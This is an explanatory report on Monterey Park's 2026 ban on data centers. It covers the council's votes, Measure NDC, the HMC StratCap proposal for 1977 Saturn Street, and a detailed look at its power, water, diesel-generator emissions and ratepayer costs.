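# Monterey Park's Ban on Data Centers: The February 2026 Council Vote, Its Causes and Its Consequences

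## What happened in Monterey Park, and what does a reader need to know first?

Monterey Park, a Los Angeles suburb of about 60,000 people, banned data centers in 2026, first through its city council and then through a public vote. A data center is a building used mainly to house networked computers that store and process data, along with their power and cooling equipment. On February 4, 2026, all five council members agreed to start drafting a ballot measure to prohibit data centers anywhere in the city.

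A single proposal led to the vote. HMC StratCap, a US subsidiary of the Australian investment firm HMC Capital, had applied to build a data center at 1977 Saturn Street, in the Saturn Park business park. By February, the project had drawn two months of protest. Streetsblog LA reported in *Monterey Park to Draft Ballot Measure Banning Data Centers* (2026) that, on the day of the meeting, the city received a letter threatening a lawsuit if it went ahead with a measure. The council voted to go ahead anyway just after midnight, which was technically February 5.

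The vote did not yet ban data centers, as De Anda (2026) noted in *Voters could decide fate of proposed Monterey Park data center*. In its more cautious announcement, *Monterey Park City Council Directs Staff to Explore Options* (2026), the city said staff would return on March 4 with options, including zoning rules that the council could adopt by itself and the "possible development" of a ballot measure.

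The prospect of a public vote drew outside attention to Monterey Park. Other American towns had temporarily halted data centers, but Huang wrote in *Developer pulls Monterey Park data center plan after backlash* that Monterey Park would be the first to ban them at the ballot box, and that opponents elsewhere in the region saw it as a test of what local organizing could do. After the election, the Los Angeles Times reported that the city had become the first in the nation to do so. Governing republished the story as *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers*, with a more cautious summary under the headline that the city "appears to be" the first.

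The case also arose during a national debate over data centers. HSJ Chronicle's *City Draws the Line on Data Centers* cited a March Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers in their area. CoStar's *US data center backlash takes shape in Los Angeles* cites the nonprofit Data Center Watch, which counted about $64 billion in projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. That total includes projects that were only delayed, so it is a better measure of how widespread the opposition was than of how much building it prevented.

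### The city

Monterey Park lies in the San Gabriel Valley, roughly eight miles east of downtown Los Angeles. Census Reporter's *Monterey Park, CA* puts its population at 59,639 on 7.7 square miles, or nearly 7,800 people per square mile. In a city this dense, even business parks are close to homes, and the nearest home was less than 500 feet from the proposed data center. Close to two thirds of residents are Asian American, about 38,100 people in 2024 according to Data USA's *Monterey Park, CA*, and another 15,700 are Hispanic.

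A five-member council governs the city. Voters in each of five districts elect one member, normally for a four-year term, and one of the five serves as mayor. In February 2026 the members were Mayor Elizabeth Yang, Henry Lo, Vinh Ngo, Jose Sanchez and Thomas Wong. This was the council during the dispute, and *2022 Election Information* (City of Monterey Park, 2022) gives November 2026 as the end of the terms for Districts 1 and 5. Two city staff members were also involved: Karl Berger, the city attorney, and Timothy Hou, the director of community development, whose department handles planning.

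### What data centers do, and why AI needs more of them

Anything a person does online happens on a computer somewhere, usually in a data center. ABC7's *Monterey Park neighbors push back on proposed data center* lists social media, cloud storage and artificial intelligence among the services that run on these computers. De Anda adds streaming and online shopping. The computers run day and night and turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center needs a cooling system as well as a large power connection. Most also have backup generators, usually diesel, in case the grid fails.

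AI has increased demand for data centers because it takes so much computation. A server does far more arithmetic to produce an answer from an AI model than to send out a stored photograph, and it does that arithmetic on specialized chips that draw a lot of power. Training a model can occupy thousands of those chips for weeks. More use of AI therefore requires more data centers, and more electricity for each one.

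California has about 300 data centers, the third most of any state, but the recent boom in very large AI facilities has been centered in Virginia, Texas, Georgia, Illinois and Arizona, according to the Los Angeles Times story in Governing. California's planned facilities are fewer and smaller because of high electricity rates, expensive land and regulation. At just under 50 megawatts, the Saturn Street project was modest compared with the very large AI facilities in other states, but it was very large for Monterey Park.

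### Megawatts and gigawatt-hours

A megawatt (MW) measures how fast a building is using electricity at a given moment, much as miles per hour measures how fast a car is going. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) measures an amount of electricity, like the miles the car has covered, and equals 1,000 MW drawn for one hour. A building that draws a constant 10 MW for 100 hours uses 1 GWh.

Press coverage of data centers often confuses power with energy. Streetsblog LA, for example, wrote that the Saturn Street project would use nearly 50 megawatts "a day". A megawatt is a rate, so "a day" adds nothing; the number is the most power the facility would draw at any one moment. The energy it would use in a year, measured in gigawatt-hours, depends on how close to that peak it runs and for how many hours.

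### How a California city decides what may be built

Every California city has a general plan that governs how land is used. The plan's Land Use Element sets out what may be built where. The zoning code, a section of the municipal code, divides the city into zones and lists the uses allowed in each. It is much more detailed than the general plan but must agree with it, so it cannot allow anything the plan prohibits.

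In most California cities, the council can amend the general plan by its own vote. But in Monterey Park, voters adopted the plan's current Land Use Element through Measure JJ in 2020. Berger told the council in March that only another public vote could change the element, and compared it to a "land-use constitution", according to CALÓ News' *Monterey Park City Council Meeting (March 4)*. The council kept its power over zoning, so the city has two bans, one in the Land Use Element and one in the zoning code.

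A council changes zoning by ordinance, a local law. It introduces a regular ordinance at one meeting (the "first reading") and adopts it at a later one, after which there is normally a waiting period before it takes effect. An urgency ordinance takes effect as soon as the council adopts it. The group No Data Center Monterey Park announced in *Monterey Park Makes History* that the council had passed three ordinances on April 20, 2026. The transcript, *MPK City Council Meeting, April 20, 2026*, confirms this for only one of them, an urgency ordinance. The other two were regular ordinances, which the council only introduced that night. Residents still got an immediate ban, because the urgency ordinance was enough to put one in force.

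A city's power to refuse a building depends on the kind of approval its code requires. Staff must grant a ministerial approval if the application meets fixed, objective standards, but officials use judgment in deciding on a discretionary approval and may refuse it. A development agreement, which is a contract that the city negotiates with a developer and the council must approve by ordinance, is strongly discretionary. Hou told the council in April that Saturn Park's rules had allowed ministerial approval for a "data processing facility" but required environmental review and a development agreement for a "data center." Under those rules, HMC StratCap could not build without the council's consent, whatever happened to the ballot measure.

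A moratorium is a temporary ban on accepting or processing applications for a type of building. It prevents anyone from winning approval under the old rules while a city works out new ones. The council adopted a 45-day moratorium in January (*City Council Adopts Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Government Code section 65858, which the City of Monterey Park (2026) cited in its notice of a hearing on an extension, allows a council to extend a moratorium to study the issue and draft new regulations. In March the council used that section to extend the moratorium to January 21, 2027, according to the city's press release *Monterey Park City Council Places Data Center Prohibition on June 2 Ballot* (2026).

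In California, residents can put a city measure on the ballot by collecting signatures, or the city council can put it there itself. Monterey Park's council did so under Elections Code section 9222, without a petition. Its resolutions, which the city sent to the county under the cover of *Resolution No. 2026-R5* (2026), called a special election and set out the full text of Measure NDC. The measure needed a simple majority and would become binding ten days after the council certified the results. After that, only the voters could end the ban. The city's press release mistakenly described the measure as a change to the municipal code. The text amends the Land Use Element, which governs zoning, and directs the council to make the zoning consistent with it.

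Los Angeles County ran the election together with the statewide primary. It certified the count on June 26, according to its Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk's *Certified Election Results for the 2026 Statewide Direct Primary Election* (2026).

### Environmental review under CEQA

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. For a private building, the agency is usually the city, and a consulting firm often does much of the technical work. Monterey Park was the lead agency in this case, and its *Public Review Draft Initial Study/Mitigated Negative Declaration* (2024) lists the engineering and planning firm Kimley-Horn as consultant.

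The city starts with an initial study to check whether the project could have "significant" effects in areas such as air quality, noise, water and traffic. If changes the developer agrees to would leave no significant effects on the environment, the city can prepare a mitigated negative declaration (MND), a shorter document that states this conclusion. If the project may still have a significant effect, the city must prepare a full environmental impact report (EIR), which must examine the effects in depth and compare alternatives to the project. The city must also answer the public's comments on the EIR in writing.

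The city chose the shorter document for the Saturn Street project. Its *Notice of Intent to Adopt a Mitigated Negative Declaration* (2024) set a public comment period from October 31 to December 2, 2024, and listed the subjects on which the developer would have to take protective measures: cultural resources, tribal cultural resources, fossils and hazardous materials. The list left out air quality, noise, water and energy, which residents later fought over, because the city had concluded that the project's effects on them would be less than significant without such measures.

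The document was a draft, and the city had announced only that it intended to adopt it. Almost a year passed before the city scheduled a council hearing on the project (*1977 Saturn Data Center City Council Public Hearing Notice*, 2025). On December 19, 2025, the applicant asked for a postponement (*Public Hearing Continued for Proposed Data Center Project in Monterey Park*, 2025), and by the February meeting the applicant had agreed to a full environmental impact report (EIR). Opponents were right that the project had no EIR, but it had gone through a less thorough environmental review.

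### Timeline

The information about HMC StratCap's withdrawal comes from ArcaMax's description of a letter, and the election result comes from Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2024 | The city released the draft MND for public comment. | City of Monterey Park |
| November 19, 2025 | The city had set this date for a council hearing, in a notice it posted on October 30. | City of Monterey Park |
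| January 21, 2026 | The council adopted a 45-day moratorium. | City of Monterey Park |
| February 4, 2026 | The council voted to start drafting a ballot measure. | Streetsblog LA |
| March 4, 2026 | The council placed the measure on the June ballot. | City of Monterey Park |
| March 31, 2026 | HMC StratCap withdrew its application. | ArcaMax |
| April 20, 2026 | The council banned data centers by urgency ordinance and introduced two regular ordinances. | *MPK City Council Meeting, April 20, 2026* |
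| June 2, 2026 | Voters approved Measure NDC with 88 percent of the vote. | Fox Business |

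## What did the developer propose, and what did it offer the city?

HMC StratCap wanted to demolish an empty office building and put up a data center of about the same size. The site covers 15.8 acres in the southeast of Monterey Park, less than half a mile north of the 60 freeway. According to the October 2024 study by the City of Monterey Park, the two-story office building dates from 1979, and a bank had offices and a data center there until 2016. Since then the property has had only routine maintenance. It has one diesel backup generator, while the new data center would have had at least 14.

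Offices and parking lots lie south of the property, across Saturn Street. La Loma Park, a plant nursery and the water tanks of the La Loma Reservoir are to the north, with houses beyond them. More houses are to the west, and the property borders residential lots at its northwest edge. The developer planned a six-foot masonry wall there, with a planted strip at least three feet wide.

### Why developers wanted the site

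The site's main attraction was electricity. A substation lowers the voltage of power from long-distance lines so that local lines can carry it, and it can take on a large new customer only if it has spare capacity. Otherwise, the developer may wait years for the utility to build more. Southern California Edison's Mesa substation is a short distance south of the site, and Edison had recently upgraded it to roughly double its capacity, according to Bisnow's *Monterey Park Votes To Explore A Permanent Data Center Ban*. Another Edison substation, Newmark, is close by.

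Few places near Los Angeles have that advantage. Bisnow named Monterey Park, Vernon and El Segundo among the handful where cheaper power or upgraded equipment made data centers attractive. The region also appeals to developers because of One Wilshire, a downtown building that is a major communications hub for the Pacific Rim.

Edison confirmed that it could supply the project. It would have had to run a 66-kilovolt line to the site on seven or eight new steel poles and install new relays at the Mesa and Newmark substations to detect faults and cut the power. The City of Monterey Park considered this work minor.

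### Two versions of the building

The 2024 study describes a one-story building of 218,400 square feet. It would have been 36 feet tall, or 46.5 feet including the screens around its rooftop equipment. Clients would have used the space for their own servers, but LA Public Press' *Data Center Boom Coming to San Gabriel Valley. Residents had no idea* pointed out that the city's documents did not name any.

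At full load the data center would have drawn 49.9 MW, with 36 MW going to the computers and most of the rest to cooling. The site plan shows 3,584 server cabinets at 10 kilowatts each, which accounts for the 36 MW. A cabinet full of the latest AI chips can draw more than ten times as much, so the design looks more suited to general cloud computing, or to running AI models on a modest scale, than to training the largest ones.

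The developer probably chose to stay just under 50 MW deliberately. California requires more paperwork and a longer approval process above that level, a real estate broker told Nilesh Christopher for the article *'You're a liar'*.

The plan placed 14 diesel generators of 4 MW each in an equipment yard of about 75,000 square feet behind the building. Twelve would have run during a power failure, and two were spares. Those twelve would have produced 48 MW, slightly less than the building's peak demand, although the study treats them as sufficient. The roof would have held 23 chillers to remove the servers' heat. The study's text gives each chiller a capacity of 460 tons of cooling, but the site plan gives 550, so the engineers do not seem to have settled the design.

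The project had grown by the time it was due to go before the council. The hearing notice that the City of Monterey Park (2025) posted on October 30 describes a building of 247,480 square feet, 13 percent larger than the one in the study. The number of generators had also risen, to 24, according to Streetsblog LA and Je-Show Yang's *A Data Center That Uses More Power Than the Whole City*. Yang is a community health advocate who opposed the project and is not the city's mayor. Global Energy Monitor's *1977 Saturn Data Center Project power station*, which draws on city reports, lists 96 MW of diesel generators, which matches 24 generators of 4 MW each.

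| | October 2024 study | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 218,400 square feet | 247,480 square feet |
| Backup generators | 14 | 24 |
| Total generator capacity | 56 MW | 96 MW |
| Peak power demand | 49.9 MW | Nearly 50 MW |

The city did not explain the increase in its notice. Since peak demand stayed about the same, the extra generators were probably for reliability. Twenty-four is twice the number that the earlier plan would have run at once, which would fit a design with a complete duplicate set. The change still mattered to the neighbors, because operators have to test every generator regularly by running it.

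The city does not appear to have released a revised study for comment. In its notice, it relied on the 2024 study, which analyzed the smaller building and 14 generators. The developer's lawyer, James Pugh, later wrote that the city had drafted an ordinance stating that the project needed no further environmental review. His letter accompanies the City of Monterey Park's *Response to Your February 4, 2026 Letter Regarding Agenda Item 9.A* (2026).

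Relying on the old study may have been lawful. State guidelines require a new comment period only when a city substantially revises its document, for example because it has found a new significant effect. The city could have argued that a 13 percent larger building made little difference, but this would have been harder to argue about 71 percent more generators. Relying on the old study also left the public with outdated figures. In January 2026, LA Public Press was still describing a 218,400-square-foot building with 14 generators. The full environmental impact report that the developer agreed to in December would have been the chance to study the larger design.

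### Who was behind the project

The applicant named in the 2024 study was SDCF Monterey Park, LLC. LA Public Press found no company by that name in California's business register. SDCF's link to StratCap was its chief executive, Bryan Marsh, who also ran StratCap's data center real estate business. By February 2026 the applicant's lawyers were calling it HMC StratCap 1977 Saturn, LLC.

The parent company, HMC Capital, manages $18.7 billion in assets, according to Bisnow. In early 2024, it agreed to buy StratCap, an American investment manager, as the base for a large digital infrastructure business. StratCap announced the completion of the deal later that year. On December 13, 2024, a new HMC Capital fund, DigiCo Infrastructure REIT, listed on the Australian stock exchange, according to its *Annual Results* (2025). A REIT, or real estate investment trust, is a company or fund that owns property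 on behalf of its investors.

DigiCo owned two neighboring sites in Monterey Park. LAX1 was 1977 Saturn Street, and LAX2 was slightly larger and probably 1980 Saturn Street, which CoStar also lists as part of the project. Together they cover 33 acres, according to DigiCo Infrastructure REIT's *DigiCo Withdraws LAX1 Development Application* (2026). Marsh told the council that the purchases had made the company the city's largest landowner.

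The application covered only LAX1. At the council's January meeting, residents pointed to the second property and said that approving one data center would open the door to more, according to LAist's *How Monterey Park residents pushed back on a data center*. Christopher described the plans for the second property as "undisclosed." But DigiCo Infrastructure REIT's *Investor Presentation* (2025), from May of that year, had listed both properties as sites for "hyperscale" data centers, the kind that the largest cloud companies use, with 72 MW of planned computing capacity between them. The 2024 study allotted 36 MW to the computers at 1977 Saturn Street, which left 36 MW for LAX2, enough for a second data center of about the same size.

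Quartr's *AGM 2025 Presentation* (2025), a summary of DigiCo's annual meeting, gives a later figure of 66 MW for the Los Angeles development. A data center with that much capacity could not have run on the 49.9 MW in the application, so the figure may cover both sites. According to the summary, DigiCo expected approval for LAX1 by the end of 2025 and a start to construction in the second half of 2026, about a year later than the city's study had assumed.

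### The purchase and the "assurances"

StratCap was planning the data center well before HMC Capital owned the land. The first version of the site plan dates from December 15, 2023. The purchase came a year later, in December 2024, when HMC Capital bought 1977 Saturn Street from the office landlord EQ Office. The price was $39 million for LAX1 and $33.5 million for LAX2, according to Real Estate Source's *DigiCo sells LA data centre sites*. A further $10 million was payable only if the development won approval. (CoStar gives $39 million as the price of both addresses, but that seems to be the price of LAX1 alone.)

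Marsh told the council in March 2026 that the company had bought the land after the "city provided assurances about the viability of data center development," as quoted in LAist's *Monterey Park moves to ban data centers as it braces for possible lawsuit*. He also said that city officials had welcomed the project and that it had faced no widespread opposition until late 2025.

There is some support for his account. By the time of the purchase, the city had published its favorable environmental study, which a developer could reasonably take as encouragement. But the same study described the city as having "discretionary authority" over the project and listed the approvals still needed, including a development agreement. The company also knew the city could stop projects in Saturn Park, because its lawyer had objected to a moratorium there that summer, according to a Citizen Portal meeting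 summary.

The terms of the purchase also suggest that the company had no firm promise of approval. With one, it would have had little reason to make $10 million of the price depend on approval. Whatever city officials said in private, the company seems to have understood that it was taking a risk.

### Money for the city

The developer mainly offered revenue, promising the city more than $5 million a year to help pay for parks, libraries and repairs without raising residents' taxes. According to Je-Show Yang, city staff projected $6.5 million during construction and $5 million in recurring revenue in their report to the council. Yang complained that they gave no breakdown. For a city of about 60,000 people, $5 million a year is about $83 per resident.

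The estimate's reliability is hard to judge without a breakdown. Property tax alone probably could not have produced it. California's general property tax is 1 percent of assessed value, so raising $5 million would take $500 million of taxable property even if the city kept all of the tax, which it has to share with the county, schools and other agencies. The servers would have added to the taxable value, but their value falls quickly unless clients keep replacing them. The rest would have had to come from other sources, such as taxes on equipment sales or electricity use, or payments that the developer agreed to make. A fixed annual payment would be more predictable than tax revenue, which would depend on how fast clients filled the building and how often they bought new equipment.

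Je-Show Yang also asked whether the estimate included costs to the city, such as strain on infrastructure and public health. The developer answered that the project would bring in money without burdening the fire department or other emergency services.

### Jobs

The data center would have employed few people once it opened. The city's study expected up to 26 workers in the building over a full day, across all three shifts. Opponents and the press described this as "26 permanent jobs," but a building that operates seven days a week needs more employees than are present on any one day. Still, the total would have been small for a property of nearly 16 acres. The city's parking rules called for 848 spaces for a building of that size, and the developer proposed 68.

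The developer promised many more jobs during construction, over 200, but the study expected that work to take only about two years. Data centers normally take more workers to build than to run. LA Public Press cited an OpenAI data center in Texas that took 1,500 workers to build and created only about a hundred full-time jobs.

Building trades workers move from one project to the next, so temporary jobs are normal for them. Keith Harkey of Ironworkers Local 433 wrote to the city in December to support the data center, arguing that it would bring good construction jobs and more places for apprentices. At the March hearing, a member of the sheet metal workers' union accused opponents of wanting technology without the buildings it requires. "Everybody loves the juice, but they don't like how it's squeezed," he said, in Christopher's account. He also said he would fight for his members' jobs.

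### The park and the substation

The developer also offered a small public park and a $200,000 deposit toward extending a trail. Neither appears in the project description in the 2024 study, so the developer probably added them later. Under the plan described there, the developer would remove about 186 of the site's 337 trees and plant 77. Je-Show Yang called the park and trail modest for a project of this scale, said that the developer should also pay for the park's upkeep, and doubted that many families would want to spend time beside 24 diesel generators.

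The developer would have paid for a 24,000-square-foot substation in the northeast of the site, and HMC Capital said that there would be "no pass-through costs" to residents. According to the city's study, the developer would also have owned and operated the substation, although ABC7 reported that Edison would have to build one nearby. The substation would have served only the data center, so the offer to pay for it spared residents a cost more than it benefited the city. The offer also did not settle who would pay for any later work on Edison's wider network.

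### How binding was the offer?

None of these promises was binding yet. A development agreement was meant to make them so, and Pugh had proposed one as early as the summer of 2024, with additional benefits for the community. It could have set a minimum annual payment, a deadline for the park and a limit on the number of generators, but the council never voted on one.

A development agreement would have been especially important because the developer might not have stayed. DigiCo's prospectus had raised the possibility of selling part of its interest in the two Los Angeles sites once they had planning approval, according to the broker Stake. The developer's representative, Laziza Lambert, however, told residents in January that the company wanted to be "good, long-term partners." Under California law, a development agreement binds later owners of the property, so the city could have held a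 buyer to the same terms.

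## How much electricity, water, exhaust and noise would it have meant?

The data center would have used a lot of electricity but not much water. Its exhaust and noise are harder to judge, because the city never estimated the full effect of the diesel generators. Most of the figures come from the City of Monterey Park's *Public Review Draft Initial Study/Mitigated Negative Declaration 1977 Saturn Data Center Project* (2024), which covers the earlier design with 14 generators rather than the later one with 24.

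### Electricity

To estimate a year's electricity use, the city's consultants took the building's peak demand and assumed that it would run at that level all year:

49,999 kW × 8,760 hours = 437,991,240 kWh, or about 438 GWh

This is an upper bound because it assumes every server and chiller runs at full power day and night, all year. In practice, clients take time to fill a new data center, and their servers rarely all run at full power at once. The City of Monterey Park acknowledged that daily use would depend on how many servers were running and how hard.

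Reporters who wrote "50 megawatts a day" needed a different figure. At full load, the building would have used about 1,200 megawatt-hours a day.

Opponents usually compared the total with the electricity that homes use. Je-Show Yang, using a slightly lower total of 434 GWh, equated it to the use of 40,000 homes and to 1.7 times the residential use of Monterey Park. The city has about 20,000 households. Another common claim was that the data center would use three times as much electricity as the city. These claims rest on different assumptions about how much a home uses.

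| Comparison | Total assumed for the data center | Implied use per home |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 homes | 434 GWh | 10,850 kWh a year |
| 1.7 times the city's residential use | 434 GWh | About 12,800 kWh a year |
| Three times the city's use | 438 GWh | About 7,300 kWh a year, if "the city" means its homes |

The first figure is close to the average for an American home. California homes use less, typically 6,000 to 7,000 kWh a year, partly because many heat with gas and the coast is mild. At 6,500 kWh each, 438 GWh would supply about 67,000 homes. By that standard, the 40,000 figure was too low, and "three times" was about right for the city's homes.

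It was probably wrong for the city as a whole. Shops, offices, schools and hospitals use electricity too, and a total of 146 GWh for all of Monterey Park would leave very little for them. The headline on Yang's article has a similar problem, because it says the data center would use more power than "the whole city" while the article compares it only with the city's homes. The headline may still be true, but the article's figures are not enough to show it.

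All of these comparisons also use the upper bound, so they fairly describe what the building could draw but are less reliable as a forecast of what it would have drawn in an ordinary year.

### How efficient was the design?

The usual measure of a data center's efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy that goes to the computing equipment. A PUE of 1 would mean that all the energy reached the computers and none went to cooling, lighting or wiring losses.

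The City of Monterey Park expected a PUE of 1.2 and compared it with a 2019 industry average of 1.67. That average includes many old buildings, so a new one should do better. The design's peak figures give a less impressive PUE of 1.39, which is 49.9 MW divided by the 36 MW for the computers.

Both numbers could be right, because 1.2 is a "blended" figure, presumably an average over the year, and 1.39 is the worst case. The chillers had free cooling, meaning they could remove the servers' heat without running their compressors when the air outside was cool enough. Compressors use most of a chiller's electricity. With the computers at full power, a PUE of 1.2 would require cooling and other overhead to average 7.2 MW, about half of their 13.9 MW peak. That is plausible because Monterey Park has cool nights and mild winters, though it also has hot summers.

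If the city was right about the PUE, its estimate of 438 GWh was too high. With computers running at 36 MW all year and a PUE of 1.2, the data center would use 378 GWh. If the computers averaged 70 percent of full power, it would use about 265 GWh, still a lot for one building in a small city.

The city relied on the PUE to conclude that the project would not waste energy, which is one of the issues a CEQA review covers. But PUE measures only overhead, so a building can have an excellent PUE and still use as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes.

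### The study's percentages

The city also compared the project's demand with a much larger total, but the consultants mixed up two numbers. The study lists the project's demand as 0.64 percent of Southern California Edison's forecast for 2026. That is its share of all the electricity used in Los Angeles County, 68,485 GWh. Edison's forecast was 110,690 GWh, and the project's 438 GWh is 0.40 percent of that. (The study also calls the 110,690 GWh an "increase" in demand, when it is the total.) The wrong percentage made the project look bigger than it was, so the city gained nothing from the error.

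In the same chapter, the City of Monterey Park cited a forecast that demand in Edison's area would grow by about 8,000 GWh between 2024 and 2030. At full load, this building would have accounted for more than 5 percent of that growth. This gives a better sense of scale than a comparison with the county's total consumption, because almost any project looks negligible next to the consumption of millions of people, and utilities have to build for growth.

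The study's diesel figures contain a larger error. According to the text, the project would use 0.0002 percent of the county's diesel, but that covers only trucks and other vehicles. With the generators, the share is about 0.037 percent, which is nearly 200 times as much but still tiny. None of these errors would change the city's conclusions about energy, but they suggest that nobody checked the chapter very carefully.

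### Would other customers have paid more?

A large new customer can lower or raise other people's electricity rates. Much of a utility's spending goes on poles, wires and substations, which cost about the same however much power they carry. The utility recovers that money through its rates, so a customer who uses spare capacity helps pay for equipment that everyone else was already paying for.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its network and sells 10,000 GWh. It then has to collect 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover network costs. If a data center adds 438 GWh of sales and needs no new equipment, that falls to about 9.6 cents. But if the utility has to spend more than about $44 million a year to serve the data center, everyone's rates go up. In practice the break-even point would be lower, since large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households.

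The Saturn Street project had some features of the cheaper case. Edison had already expanded the Mesa substation and expected the connection to need little new work, so the data center might have helped pay for existing capacity. The main risk was that the data center would use much less power than planned, or close early, after Edison had spent money to serve it. Utilities can guard against this with deposits and minimum bills.

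HMC Capital promised residents "no pass-through costs." It could keep that promise for the substation on its own land, because the developer would have paid for and owned it. It had much less control over the cost of the shared network, which the California Public Utilities Commission, Edison's regulator, divides among customers. Yang pointed out that the commission had recently approved a special agreement to connect a large data center elsewhere, and warned that such deals may shift costs onto ratepayers.

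The developer had even less control over the cost of generating electricity. If demand grows faster than supply, utilities have to pay more for power, and all their customers share the increase. A developer can't promise to prevent this, because no single data center causes it.

This project alone would probably have raised or lowered a household's electric bill very little. An extra $10 million a year in costs, spread evenly over Edison's forecast sales, would add about 0.009 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about a dollar a year even for a home that used 10,850 kWh. The concern about rates is much stronger when applied to dozens of data centers across the region.

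### Water

Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water, which works well. By a rough calculation from the physics of evaporation, removing all the heat from 36 MW of computers this way would take about 340,000 gallons of water a day.

The Saturn Street design avoided this by using chillers that would have worked like very large air conditioners, circulating the same liquid in a closed loop and releasing the heat to the air through fans. The City of Monterey Park therefore expected cooling to use essentially no water once the loop was full. But air-cooled chillers generally need more electricity than ones that evaporate water, especially on hot days.

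The city estimated that the whole property would use 33,031 gallons of water a day, or about 12 million gallons a year. It then subtracted 29,069 gallons a day for the existing property, which left an increase of 3,962 gallons a day.

| Use | Existing property (gallons a day) | Data center (gallons a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and substation | 14,918 | 18,880 |
| Landscaping | 14,151 | 14,151 |
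| Total | 29,069 | 33,031 |

The subtraction is misleading because the 14,918 gallons attributed to the office building are what a working building of that size might use, and this one had been empty since 2016. If the landscaping still got its full share of water, the increase would have been 18,880 gallons a day, almost five times the city's figure.

The consultants estimated that the project would account for about 1 percent of the growth in water demand that the city expected between 2025 and 2045. Without the subtraction, the share rises to nearly 10 percent. The project's total water use would still have been less than half of 1 percent of the city's.

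The estimate of 33,031 gallons was also probably far too high. The consultants applied standard rates for each type of floor space, which produced almost 10,800 gallons a day for the offices and corridors, or more than 400 gallons for each of the 26 people working in the building over a day. They used the rate for a service station for the substation. They also allowed 3,299 gallons a day for the computer halls, although the developer's engineer expected 207 at most.

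Of the four fears about the project, the one about water was the least well supported. The cooling system at Saturn Street would not have evaporated water, and the developer's civil engineers had found the existing mains more than adequate. Yang cited a homeowner in Georgia who lost water pressure and safe drinking water after a data center opened nearby, but that case is a poor guide to this project.

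### Exhaust

The data center would have burned no natural gas and brought little traffic. The city expected 52 vehicle trips a day, on a street that already carried 889 vehicles. A full office building on the same land would have brought many more trips.

That left the diesel generators as the main source of pollution on the site. Los Angeles has some of the worst smog in the country, and diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which help to form it, as well as fine particles that can cause cancer. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the region, publishes daily limits above which it considers a project's emissions significant. The City of Monterey Park compared the project with them:

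| Pollutant | City's estimate (pounds a day) | District's limit (pounds a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive organic gases | 7.72 | 55 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.25 | 55 |
| Carbon monoxide | 12.38 | 550 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 0.01 | 150 |
| Coarse particles (PM10) | 0.48 | 150 |
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | 0.13 | 55 |

These results look excellent, but they leave out the generators. They cover cars and trucks, landscaping equipment, paint and consumer products. A separate table, which compares pollution on the site with local limits meant to protect nearby homes, leaves the generators out as well. (It also lists 7.54 pounds of nitrogen oxides, apparently by copying the figure for organic gases. The correct number from the first table would be 0.09.)

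The city gave two reasons for the omission. It said that because the site was close to a major substation, a power failure was "hypothetical" and any estimate of its effects would be speculative. It also expected the air district to control emissions from testing through its permits. The second reason is stronger because the generators could not have run without those permits. The first is hard to accept because the building's owner planned to spend heavily on 56 MW of backup power.

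A rough calculation shows how much the omission could matter. Federal rules allow large emergency engines to emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons combined per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, one 4 MW generator running at full power for an hour would emit about 56 pounds, slightly more than the district's daily limit for nitrogen oxides. An engine that met the strictest federal standard would emit about 6 pounds. Twelve generators running through a power failure would pass the limit within an hour even if they were the cleaner kind, and within minutes if they were the dirtier kind.

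Tests would usually last less than an hour, often at partial power, and the operator could spread them over many days. So the project might well have stayed under the limits in normal use, but that would have depended on the engines and the testing schedule, and the city's table doesn't account for either.

#### How often would the generators run?

Operators test backup generators because an engine that sits idle for months may not start when they need it. The air district generally allows up to 50 hours a year of maintenance and testing per engine. Using that maximum, the city estimated that 14 generators would burn about 199,000 gallons of diesel a year. Its stated assumptions give a slightly lower total of 193,900 gallons (14 generators × 50 hours × 277 gallons an hour).

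Routine testing would probably have used far less fuel. The noise study assumes one 15- to 30-minute test a month for each generator, or three to six hours a year. Even at full power, all 14 generators together would have burned no more than about 23,000 gallons a year in these tests.

Yang wrote that, according to the city, the generators would run only during outages. The 2024 study includes a sentence to that effect, but elsewhere it describes generator testing at some length. Yang had better grounds for asking how often the tests would happen, how long they would last and whether anyone would monitor the air. The study contains assumptions about the tests' frequency and duration, but no commitments.

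Ten more generators would have raised all of these numbers by 71 percent. At 50 hours each, 24 generators would have burned about 332,000 gallons of diesel a year. Each generator was to have a 7,000-gallon tank, enough for 24 hours, so the later design could have stored up to 168,000 gallons near homes if it kept the same tanks. State and county fuel storage rules would have applied, including requirements for inspections and a leak prevention plan.

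#### Cancer risk

The city estimated the cancer risk from diesel exhaust only for the two years of construction. For the most exposed residents, it came to 2.49 additional cases per million people, below the 10 per million that the air district considers significant. For people working nearby, it was 0.11 per million. The expected number of additional cases in the surrounding population was 0.0002, against a limit of 0.5. The consultants also checked for illnesses other than cancer and found exposure at 0.3 percent of the level that would cause concern.

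Construction dust would have come closer to a limit. On the worst days of site preparation, coarse particles would have reached 6.5 pounds, against a local limit of 8. That estimate assumes workers would water the exposed ground three times a day.

There was no such estimate for the decades the generators would have operated. The City of Monterey Park left that to the air district, whose Rule 1401 limits the added cancer risk from new equipment to 1 per million, or 10 per million with the best available controls on toxic emissions. The rule would have provided real protection, but it applies to each "permit unit", which would normally mean each generator, and the neighbors would have breathed the exhaust of all of them. Another district rule covers the combined risk from a facility once it exists.

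The combined risk may well have been low, because the generators would normally run so little. But under the city's plan, the council would have voted on the project before anyone had calculated that risk.

#### Greenhouse gases

Almost all of the project's greenhouse gas emissions would have come from the power plants that supplied its electricity. The city estimated 85,309 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, of which electricity accounted for 83,020 tons and the generators for 2,062. The total is about 1.4 tons for every resident of Monterey Park.

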